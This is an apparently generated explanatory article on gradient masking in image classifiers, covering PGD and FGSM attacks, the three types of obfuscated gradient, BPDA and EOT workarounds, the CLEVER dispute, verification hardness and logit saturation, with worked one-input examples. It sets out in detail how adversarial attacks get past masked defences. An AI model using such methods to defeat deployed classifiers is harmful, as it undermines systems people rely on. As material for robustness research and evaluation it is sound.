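# How gradient masking makes a model look robust when it is not

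## What gradient attacks do and what it means to mask a gradient

Gradient masking makes a machine learning model look harder to fool than it is, because the usual way of testing it stops working. An image classifier, for example, is a program that labels pictures. It may label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel one that someone has altered very slightly to cause an error. Researchers measure a model's resistance to such alterations by trying to make them. Most standard methods rely on the gradient, which describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its input. If the gradient provides no useful information, these methods fail, but alterations that would fool the model may still exist.

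### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within an agreed limit, so that the model gets it wrong. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), adding a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier confidently label it a gibbon. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) altered a picture of a stop sign so that a neural network classified it as a yield sign, though the two pictures look the same to a person. Similar attacks have worked against speech recognisers, malware detectors and text classifiers. Images are the easiest case because pixel values, unlike words, vary almost continuously.

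Without a limit on the change, the problem is trivial because an attacker could replace the panda with a gibbon. Researchers therefore fix a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which is the largest size allowed. If $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the change, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example when $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ and the model assigns it a label other than $y$.

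Two norms are the most common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, every colour value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the usual digital scale, and all of them may move at once. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total. The two budgets permit different attacks. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per picture, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 forbids that but would let an attacker move one value by half its range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, adopted these two budgets for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for the larger pictures of the ImageNet collection.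 Changes of these sizes should not alter a picture's true label.

Every possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension per colour value, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. A correctly classified picture has an adversarial example if a region with a different label reaches inside the budget around it. The position of the boundary alone therefore determines whether an adversarial example exists, but an attack's ability to find it also depends on other things, above all the gradient.

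### One step of PGD

The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, increases as the model with weights $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct label $y$ for the input $x$. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. After training has adjusted the weights to lower the loss, an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases slightly.

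The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

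Here $x^t$ is the altered picture after $t$ steps. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, which is +1 if raising the corresponding value raises the loss, −1 if raising it lowers the loss, and 0 if the entry is zero. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. The projection $\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one.

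Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If its gradient entry stays positive, four steps raise it to 108. A fifth would raise it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the entry later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value starts to fall. This is the advantage over FGSM, which uses only the directions computed at the original picture. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change when its length exceeds the budget.

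Attackers normally start PGD from a random point inside the budget and may restart it many times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. Their argument persuaded the field, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. But the conjecture covers only what attacks can find using gradients, so it gives no reason to trust a model whose gradients are broken.

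PGD gets its direction only from the gradient. If the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is zero and the picture doesn't change. If the gradient is wrong, PGD may move the picture away from the nearest adversarial example. Smallness alone does less harm. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so an entry a million times smaller than normal produces the same step, provided the computer can still represent it accurately.

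### White-box, transfer and query attacks

PGD in its plain form is a white-box attack, which means the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. Real attackers often lack this access. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the main reason to study white-box attacks anyway is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

In a query attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing them for neighbouring inputs. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can still trace the decision boundary by finding where the label changes.

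A transfer attack instead exploits the fact that an adversarial example for one model often fools another. The attacker builds a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the results to the target. Papernot and colleagues did this with access only to the target's labels. They used the target to label a small set of inputs and trained a substitute on those labels. They then used the substitute's derivatives to choose new inputs in directions where its output was changing, and got labels for those from the target too. After several rounds, they attacked the substitute. The target, a network hosted by the company MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of the resulting pictures.

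A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. If they succeed less often, something is wrong with the white-box attack, and a likely cause is the gradient it relies on.

### Measured robust accuracy

Ideally, an evaluation would measure a model's worst-case robustness, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. Computing this exactly is generally intractable. Croce and colleagues note that with norm-based budgets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Certification methods can prove a lower bound, but the bound is often far below the true value, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

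Researchers measure robust accuracy by running an attack on every test input and calculating the share that the model still gets right. For a deterministic model, this measurement can never be lower than worst-case robustness, since each successful attack finds a real adversarial example. But it can be much higher, since an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

Accuracy under attack became the field's standard measure mostly because it is practical. It applies to large networks, and it gives a single percentage by which models tested with the same attack and budget can be ranked. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one query attack that uses no gradient. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed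 to break. In *VanillaBench*, a study of 186 adversarially trained models from that leaderboard, Bunzel (2026) observes that papers on new robust models still largely report accuracy on unaltered inputs and accuracy under a standard attack such as AutoAttack. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study, these are 93.6% and 75.28%, so the attacks broke about 18 of every 100 images. These figures alone don't show how many of the remaining 75 a better attack would break.

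### Where the term comes from

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar stored example. A small change to the input usually leaves the most similar example the same, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The substitute attack avoids this problem because the substitute has its own gradients. It also worked against defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on another network's probabilities.

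The term "gradient masking" is fairly literal. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) explains that some defences reduce a model's sensitivity by minimising its gradients during training. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the defended model's output is flat around the training points, so an attacker starting there cannot tell which way to change the input. A substitute model for the same task has a slope at the same place, and following that slope leads to an input that both models get wrong.

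OpenAI illustrates the argument with a classifier that outputs percentages, such as "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture changes those percentages a little, and the gradient shows which changes favour "cat". If the classifier instead outputs only the most likely label, "airplane", the gradient disappears. But the decision boundary has not moved, so the classifier still labels the same pictures "cat".

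### Three types of obfuscated gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the terms now used in the subject. It examined nine recently published defences and concluded that seven relied on what it called obfuscated gradients, which it sorted into three types.

A shattered gradient is absent or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or introduces numerical error. For example, rounding each pixel to one of a few levels shatters the gradient because the rounded value stays constant as the pixel changes, then jumps to the next level. The derivative is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

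A defence makes its gradients stochastic when it makes random choices at test time, such as resizing each picture by a random amount before classifying it. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the model under one set of choices, but the defence will make different choices on the next run.

Long chains of computation can make a gradient vanish or explode. Some defences pass the input through a network repeatedly before classifying it, so the overall gradient is a product with one factor for each pass. Such a product easily shrinks towards zero or grows out of control. Saturation can also make a gradient vanish, because an output very close to its limit barely changes when the input does.

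Croce and colleagues set similar entry rules for RobustBench. They excluded models that have zero gradients, use randomness at test time, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack tests such models reliably. This does not mean the models cannot be robust, and they noted that randomness can improve robustness and support provable guarantees.

Athalye and colleagues used "obfuscated gradients" more narrowly than "gradient masking", only for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, whether or not the designer intended it. Masking in general can also emerge from training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack and found that the networks had learned to make that attack less effective. The loss curved so sharply near each input that its gradient there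 poorly predicted the loss further away. The gradient had not shrunk, and in one network its average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary version. Training can also produce masking when there is no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers of voting data, which appeared because very confident outputs reached the limits of computer arithmetic.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating gradient masking as a matter of degree and measuring its extent, much as one measures overfitting. This seems right, because a model's gradients can be misleading for some inputs and useful for others.

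### BPDA, EOT and adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues also supplied the standard remedies. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real defence to compute the model's output, but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence only cleans up the picture, so its output closely resembles its input, the approximation can simply return its input unchanged.

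Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness in a defence by averaging the gradient over many random runs at each step of the attack. This average estimates the gradient of the model's expected output, since $\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t}[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t}[\nabla f(t(x))]$, where $t$ is a random transformation and $f$ is the classifier.

Both are usually part of an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this kind of attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and is bound only by the agreed limits on access and budget.

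### How anyone can tell

A model can score well against PGD because its decision boundary is far from the inputs or because its gradient is useless to the attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and a success rate that does not rise when larger perturbations are allowed. Other researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the five signs do not cover every case, so a model can show none of them and still score well because of masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends adaptive attacks together with transfer, query and random-noise attacks.

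Mathematical analysis can show that a given operation must destroy the gradient, but not whether there was an adversarial example to find. Exact verification, which is feasible for small networks, and attacks that use no gradient can determine whether one exists for particular inputs. Observations of ordinary trained networks show how masking arises unintentionally.

The largest body of evidence comes from re-attacks, in which researchers build an adaptive attack against a published defence. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. A successful re-attack therefore shows that the published figure was too high, but not always why, since the new attack may have succeeded partly by taking more steps. Controlled experiments test the cause by changing one component, such as the random noise in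 a defence, and holding the rest fixed. Audits of many defences give some idea of how common the problem is, at least among the defences the auditors chose.

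## Why a failed attack does not bound the worst case

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. A classifier is robust at an input $x$ if it correctly labels every point in the ball of permitted inputs around $x$. An attack tries perhaps a few thousand of these points, a tiny fraction of the total. If the model mislabels one of them, it is not robust at $x$, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on that point. If the model labels them all correctly, it may still mislabel a point the attack didn't try.

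The same holds for distances. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.02, then 0.02 is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A security guarantee needs a lower bound, which would show that the boundary is at least $\epsilon$ away. Failed attacks don't provide a lower bound, no matter how many there are.

### Measured accuracy errs in one direction

When an attack misses an adversarial example that exists, the evaluation wrongly counts that input as robust. For a deterministic model, measured robust accuracy is therefore higher than worst-case accuracy by the share of inputs where this happens. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the corresponding gap in loss and calls it the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

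In ordinary testing, the average loss on fresh test pictures may come out too high or too low by chance, and using more pictures shrinks the error. The loss under attack is biased, so more pictures only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Better attacks can reduce this bias. If an evaluator counts an input as broken whenever any attack breaks it, each new attack can only move the measured robustness closer to the true value.

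*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that there is no limit to how badly a search can miss the worst case. Suppose a function equals 1, which counts as a failure, on a tiny part of its domain and 0 elsewhere. If that part is one millionth of the domain, a search that draws 1,000 independent random points misses it 99.9% of the time. Choosing each point based on earlier results would hardly help, because every miss returns the same 0.

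Trained networks can also have adversarial examples that attacks fail to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of small networks deliberately trained to hide adversarial examples from PGD and AutoAttack. It was built to catch errors in programs meant to prove robustness.

### The first-order estimate and what it drops

Attacks usually do much better than blind sampling because the loss has a slope to follow. Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L$. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the best choice is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$. Adding up the contributions gives the first-order estimate of the largest possible increase:

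$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\|g\|_1.$$

FGSM changes every input value by the full budget, in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. The estimated increase in loss is the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so changes too small to notice can have a large combined effect. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 picture have an average absolute value of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 gives an estimated increase of 0.96. With cross-entropy loss, an increase of that size divides the probability of the correct label by about 2.6.

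But the estimate uses only the slope at $x$ itself. If the loss is twice differentiable, the exact expression has another term:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(x+s\delta)\,\delta \quad \text{for some } s \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Let $a$ bound the curvature throughout the ball, so that $|\delta^\top H\delta|$ never exceeds $a\epsilon^2$. Then the first-order estimate is wrong by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}a\epsilon^2$.

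The slope term grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the curvature bound in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. They are equal at $\epsilon = 2\|g\|_1/a$, and above that budget curvature can outweigh slope. This crossover budget is small when the loss bends sharply, as in the networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied, or when the gradient at $x$ is small. If $g=0$, the estimate predicts no increase at any budget, but the loss may rise by as much as $\tfrac{1}{2}a\epsilon^2$. PGD can follow a curved loss only if it has a usable initial direction.

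Even the corrected formula fails if the function is discontinuous, because the slope and curvature can both be zero at a point while the function's value jumps a short distance away.

### A classifier with one input

Suppose a classifier has a single input $x$ and the score $20(x-0.52)$. It assigns class A when the score is zero or below, and class B when it is above zero. The input is 0.503, correctly in class A, and the budget is 0.03, so an attacker can reach anything from 0.473 to 0.533. The boundary is at 0.52, only 0.017 from the input. The attacker wants to raise the score, which starts at −0.34. The slope is 20, so the first-order estimate of the largest increase is 0.6, which is exact because the score is a straight line. PGD reaches 0.533, where the score is 0.26 and the class is B.

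Now suppose the model rounds its input up to the next hundredth, using the staircase function $h(x) = \mathrm{ceil}(100x)/100$, before it computes the score. The input 0.503 becomes 0.51, and the score becomes −0.2.

| | Plain classifier | With the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 0.503 | −0.34 | −0.2 |
| Gradient at 0.503 | 20 | 0 |
| Estimated largest increase in score | 0.6 | 0 |
| Actual largest increase in score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
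| Distance to the change of class | 0.017 | 0.017 |

These two classifiers give the same label to every input, because $x$ rounded up exceeds 0.52 only if $x$ already does. Neither is robust at 0.503, but PGD started there immediately finds an adversarial example for the first and never moves on the second, where the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

A random start would sometimes make the attack succeed, since about a fifth of the permitted range lies above 0.52. But if the class changed only when ten such inputs all exceeded 0.52, a random start would land in the right place only about once in 4.4 million tries. BPDA is far more reliable. It replaces the staircase's slope with that of a straight line, so the gradient is 20 again and the attack reaches 0.533.

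### The dispute over CLEVER

Attacks give only upper bounds. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that tries to estimate a lower bound directly. It starts from a sound theorem. If the correct class leads a rival by a margin $m$, and the slope of that margin never exceeds $K$ (a Lipschitz constant) anywhere in the ball, then no change smaller than $m/K$ can close the lead. For the plain classifier above, the margin is 0.34 and the slope is 20, so the theorem gives 0.017, which is exactly the right distance.

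$K$ is hard to find because it depends on the steepest point in the whole ball. Weng and colleagues estimated it from samples. For each picture, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points, computed the gradient at every point and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have a ceiling, to these 500 maxima and took the fitted ceiling as $K$. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

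Their own results showed that the score was not always a true lower bound, which can never exceed the size of a known adversarial example. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded that size on up to 25% of pictures, though usually by a small amount. For the two other large networks they tested, it did so on at most 4%.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that CLEVER only estimates a bound, because its random samples can miss the points where the network's output changes. In its example, a staircase function is placed in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. Random points almost never land exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero, the estimated $K$ is zero, and CLEVER gives the network the best possible score.

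The theorem requires a Lipschitz function, and a staircase isn't one, so Goodfellow replaced each vertical jump with a very steep ramp. The function now meets the condition, but a random sample is less likely to land on a ramp as the ramps get narrower.

In the one-input example, suppose each ramp fills a hundred-millionth of its step. The true $K$ then rises from 20 to 2 billion, and the theorem, applied correctly, guarantees a radius of only $10^{-10}$, which is valid but useless. But there is about a 99.5% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss the ramps, in which case CLEVER reports the largest radius it can.

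Goodfellow added that no function computed digitally meets the condition, because rounding turns every slope into tiny jumps. When units saturate, their gradients can also round to zero without warning. A user who gets a good score then cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that CLEVER works on the network's raw scores, before the final step that turns them into probabilities, and so avoids saturation in that step. For staircases they adopt BPDA, which requires knowing that the staircases are there. They intend CLEVER for a network's designers, who know what they have put in front of it.

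They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3, and the other was JPEG compression. Neither raised the score. Against the most easily confused class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with fewer colour bits and 0.115 with JPEG.

This deals with the staircase objection in practice, provided the user knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knows what is removing the gradient may be able to work around it. The fix doesn't address his main point. With BPDA, the sampled gradients belong to a different function from the one under test, so the theorem no longer covers them. It also doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed. The same paper extends the score to second order, using the curvature term above, but it estimates the largest curvature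 by sampling too, so the score is still an estimate rather than a bound.

### Why exact answers are expensive

The true distance is hard to compute in general. The underlying problem is to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output $\max(0,s)$ for an input $s$.

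The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can check a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$c = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. To negate a variable, the network computes $1-p$. It then adds the results for all $n$ clauses, and the total can reach $n$ only if the formula has a solution. Further ReLUs exclude inputs between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A fast, exact verifier for every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

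Running the network once is enough to check a proposed adversarial example, but there is no known general way to write a short proof that none exists. Similarly, an attack can show that an adversarial example exists, but its failure doesn't show that there are none.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, under stated conditions, even estimating a network's worst output to within a fixed error is NP-hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the hardness to networks with random noise in their parameters, so it does not depend on finely tuned weights.

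NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real queries are manageable. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, but a good verifier can rule out most of these in large groups. Katz and colleagues tested a 300-ReLU network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. At one input, they found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in about ten minutes that none existed within 0.025, so the nearest one lies between those distances. At another input, proving that there were no adversarial examples within 0.01 took 6 seconds, while proving it for 0.1 took about four hours.

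### What a certificate adds

A certified lower bound is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius. The faster methods find one by overestimating the range of outputs the network can produce. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, the usual relaxation allows its output to be anything up to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the real output is 0. If even this looser network can't change class within the radius, the real one can't either, but if it can, the result is inconclusive. In exchange for this looseness, such methods run in polynomial time, while complete verifiers may need exponential time, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

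Certificates of this kind don't rely on the gradient at sampled points, so masking cannot inflate them. In the staircase classifier, with a budget of 0.01, the input lies between 0.493 and 0.513, the staircase's output between 0.50 and 0.52, and the score between −0.4 and 0, so the class cannot change. With a budget of 0.03, the same arithmetic gives a highest score of 0.4, so the method correctly does not certify the input.

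A certificate bounds worst-case robustness from below, and an attack bounds it from above. A complete verifier that runs out of time leaves a similar interval. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. The winning verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries and failed to finish 2,994. For one CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 2/255, it certified 60.28% of the test images and timed out on 14.33%, so the true figure is between 60.28% and 74.61%. For another, with a budget of 8/255, it timed out on only 1.34%, so the figure is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

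Certificates also have conditions. Randomised smoothing, for example, gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. Verifiers are also software that can contain errors, and many assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues note that an example very close to the decision boundary can change class depending on the details of the computation. In their competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or left out a required counterexample.

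## How each kind of masking removes the signal: the calculations

A gradient attack computes its direction with the chain rule, and each kind of masking spoils one factor in that calculation. Many defences put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an existing classifier $f$, so that the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla f(g(x)).$$

The Jacobian $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of rates at which each output of the preprocessor changes with each input value. The other factor is the classifier's gradient at the processed picture. If the Jacobian is zero, the product is zero, however useful the classifier's gradient is.

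In the one-input classifier, the score is now $s = 20(g(x)-0.52)$. The usual conversion to probabilities gives class B the probability $p_B = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and class A the rest. When A is correct, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^s)$, and its slope with respect to the score is $p_B$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = p_B \times 20 \times g'(x).$$

Without a preprocessor, $g'(x)=1$. The input 0.503 has a score of −0.34, so $p_B$ is 0.416 and the gradient is 8.3. This is positive, so PGD raises the input towards the boundary at 0.52.

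### Absent gradients and wrong ones

In the staircase classifier, $g'(x)$ is the factor that vanishes, and BPDA replaces it with 1. For a picture, the attack computes the classifier's own gradient at the processed picture and uses it as the gradient at the original. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues also used the smooth approximation of $g$ to compute the output, their attack became useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

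Software can also return the wrong derivative for a differentiable function. The expression $\max(0,u)-\max(0,-u)$ equals $u$ for every $u$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But automatic differentiation handles each term separately and commonly gives $\max(0,u)$ a slope of 0 at $u=0$, so it returns 0 for the whole expression at that point. Black pixels have a value of exactly 0, so with a preprocessor written this way, an attack that starts at the original picture would get a gradient of 0 for those pixels. Starting the attack at a random point removes the problem.

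A gradient can also be large, correctly computed and still useless. Goodfellow counts this as masking too, since his definition covers gradients that point in the wrong direction or are too noisy as well as those that are too small. Suppose the preprocessor adds a fine ripple:

$$g(x) = x - 0.001\,\sin(2000\pi x).$$

This moves the input by at most 0.001, so the label can differ from the plain classifier's only between 0.519 and 0.521. But the ripple is steep enough to reverse the gradient. At 0.503 the slope of $g$ is $1-2\pi$, or about −5.3, and the gradient of the loss is −44, which is five times as large as before and has the wrong sign. PGD with a step size of 0.0075 moves down to 0.4955, where the slope is positive, so it moves back to 0.503 and repeats this forever. The slope has the wrong sign at about 45% of inputs. BPDA works here too, because replacing the ripple's slope with 1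 restores the general trend.

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a practical way to test whether a gradient has a useful direction. The defence it studies passes each picture through a learned image compressor before classification. When the attack replaced the gradient of one compressor, Hyperprior, with random noise, it performed about as well as before, which suggests that the true gradient was no better than noise. The test needs support from other evidence because both versions of the attack would also fail against a model with no adversarial examples.

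Checking that the gradient is nonzero and correctly computed is less informative. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes a randomised defence and uses two such checks to argue that its gradients are not masked. The gradient's median length on ImageNet pictures was 1.67, so it was neither vanishing nor exploding. The gradient also closely predicted the rates of change measured by moving the picture a short way in random directions. These results rule out a zero gradient and gross numerical error. But the longest of these moves had an $\ell_2$ size of 0.01. Spread over the 150,528 colour values of a standard 224-by-224 picture, that changes each value by about 0.00003, some 600 times less than the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows. The ripple would pass both checks if the moves were short compared with its wavelength, because its gradient is large and the slope measured over a move of 0.00001 matches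 the computed −5.3.

### Saturation

Without the preprocessor, multiplying the score by 100 changes no labels, because the label depends only on whether the score is above zero. The boundary stays at 0.52, but the score at 0.503 falls from −0.34 to −34, and $p_B$ falls from 0.416 to about $1.7\times10^{-15}$.

In single precision, the 32-bit number format common in neural network software, the numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so the probability of class A rounds to exactly 1. A program that computes the loss from this rounded value gets $-\log 1 = 0$. The slope of the probability with respect to the score has size $p_A(1-p_A)$, which is also zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move.

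A more careful program calculates $p_B$ directly from the score. Single precision can store $1.7\times10^{-15}$ because its numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. The gradient is then about $3.4\times10^{-12}$, and since it is positive, PGD takes the same steps as on the original classifier. But if the multiplier is 1,000, $p_B$ is about $2\times10^{-148}$. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so even this calculation returns zero. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, could still store $p_B$.

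Rounding can also reverse the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, write the cross-entropy gradient in terms of the logits $z_i$, the raw scores that a network gives each class before turning them into probabilities $p_i$:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

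When $p_y$ rounds to 1, a program that evaluates the formula term by term loses the first term but keeps the others. Suppose the score above is $z_B - z_A$, and that before the multiplication by 100, $z_B$ has a slope of −10 with respect to the input and $z_A$ has a slope of −30. The difference has a slope of 20, so after the multiplication the correct gradient is $p_B \times 2{,}000$. Without the first term, the program returns $p_B \times (-1{,}000)$, which has the wrong sign, so PGD moves away from the boundary. In single precision, this can happen once the top logit leads by more than about 17, while $p_B$ itself doesn't underflow until the lead reaches about 104.

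Defensive distillation multiplies the score by nearly 100. The defence trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, often 100, and removes the division at test time. To fit the training labels, the network must learn logits about $T$ times larger than usual. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that, on handwritten digits, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

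Distillation had cut the success rate of an earlier attack to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack then produced the label they had chosen for 96.4% of the digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of digits against an undistilled network, so distillation gave no visible protection. But vanishing gradients may not explain every failed attack. Carlini and Wagner report in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the one-step FGSM attack still failed against distilled networks after this division, and that they could not explain why.

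To isolate the effect of scale, Croce and Hein divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every label unchanged. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. The same attack measured robustness much more accurately when the logits were smaller.

To make an attack independent of scale, they proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, as the loss:

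$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the top and bottom equally, so the ratio stays the same. The numerator alone already avoids saturation in the probabilities. In the one-input example with a multiplier of 1,000, the score has a slope of 20,000 everywhere. An extreme enough scale could still mask the gradient of the numerator alone, by pushing its values outside the range that the computer can store.

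Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step. They choose the scale that makes the most important part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. Let $\Delta$ be the lead of the top logit, and divide the logits so that the lead becomes $t$. With two classes, the size of the relevant factor is

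$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{t}{1+e^t},$$

which peaks at $t\approx1.28$. If $t$ is too large, the probability of the wrong class vanishes, and if it is too small, the scaling itself shrinks the gradient. The peak is broad. The second fraction is 0.278 there and 0.269 at $t=1$, the fixed value in an earlier version of the method, which fits the modest improvement over that version in their experiments.

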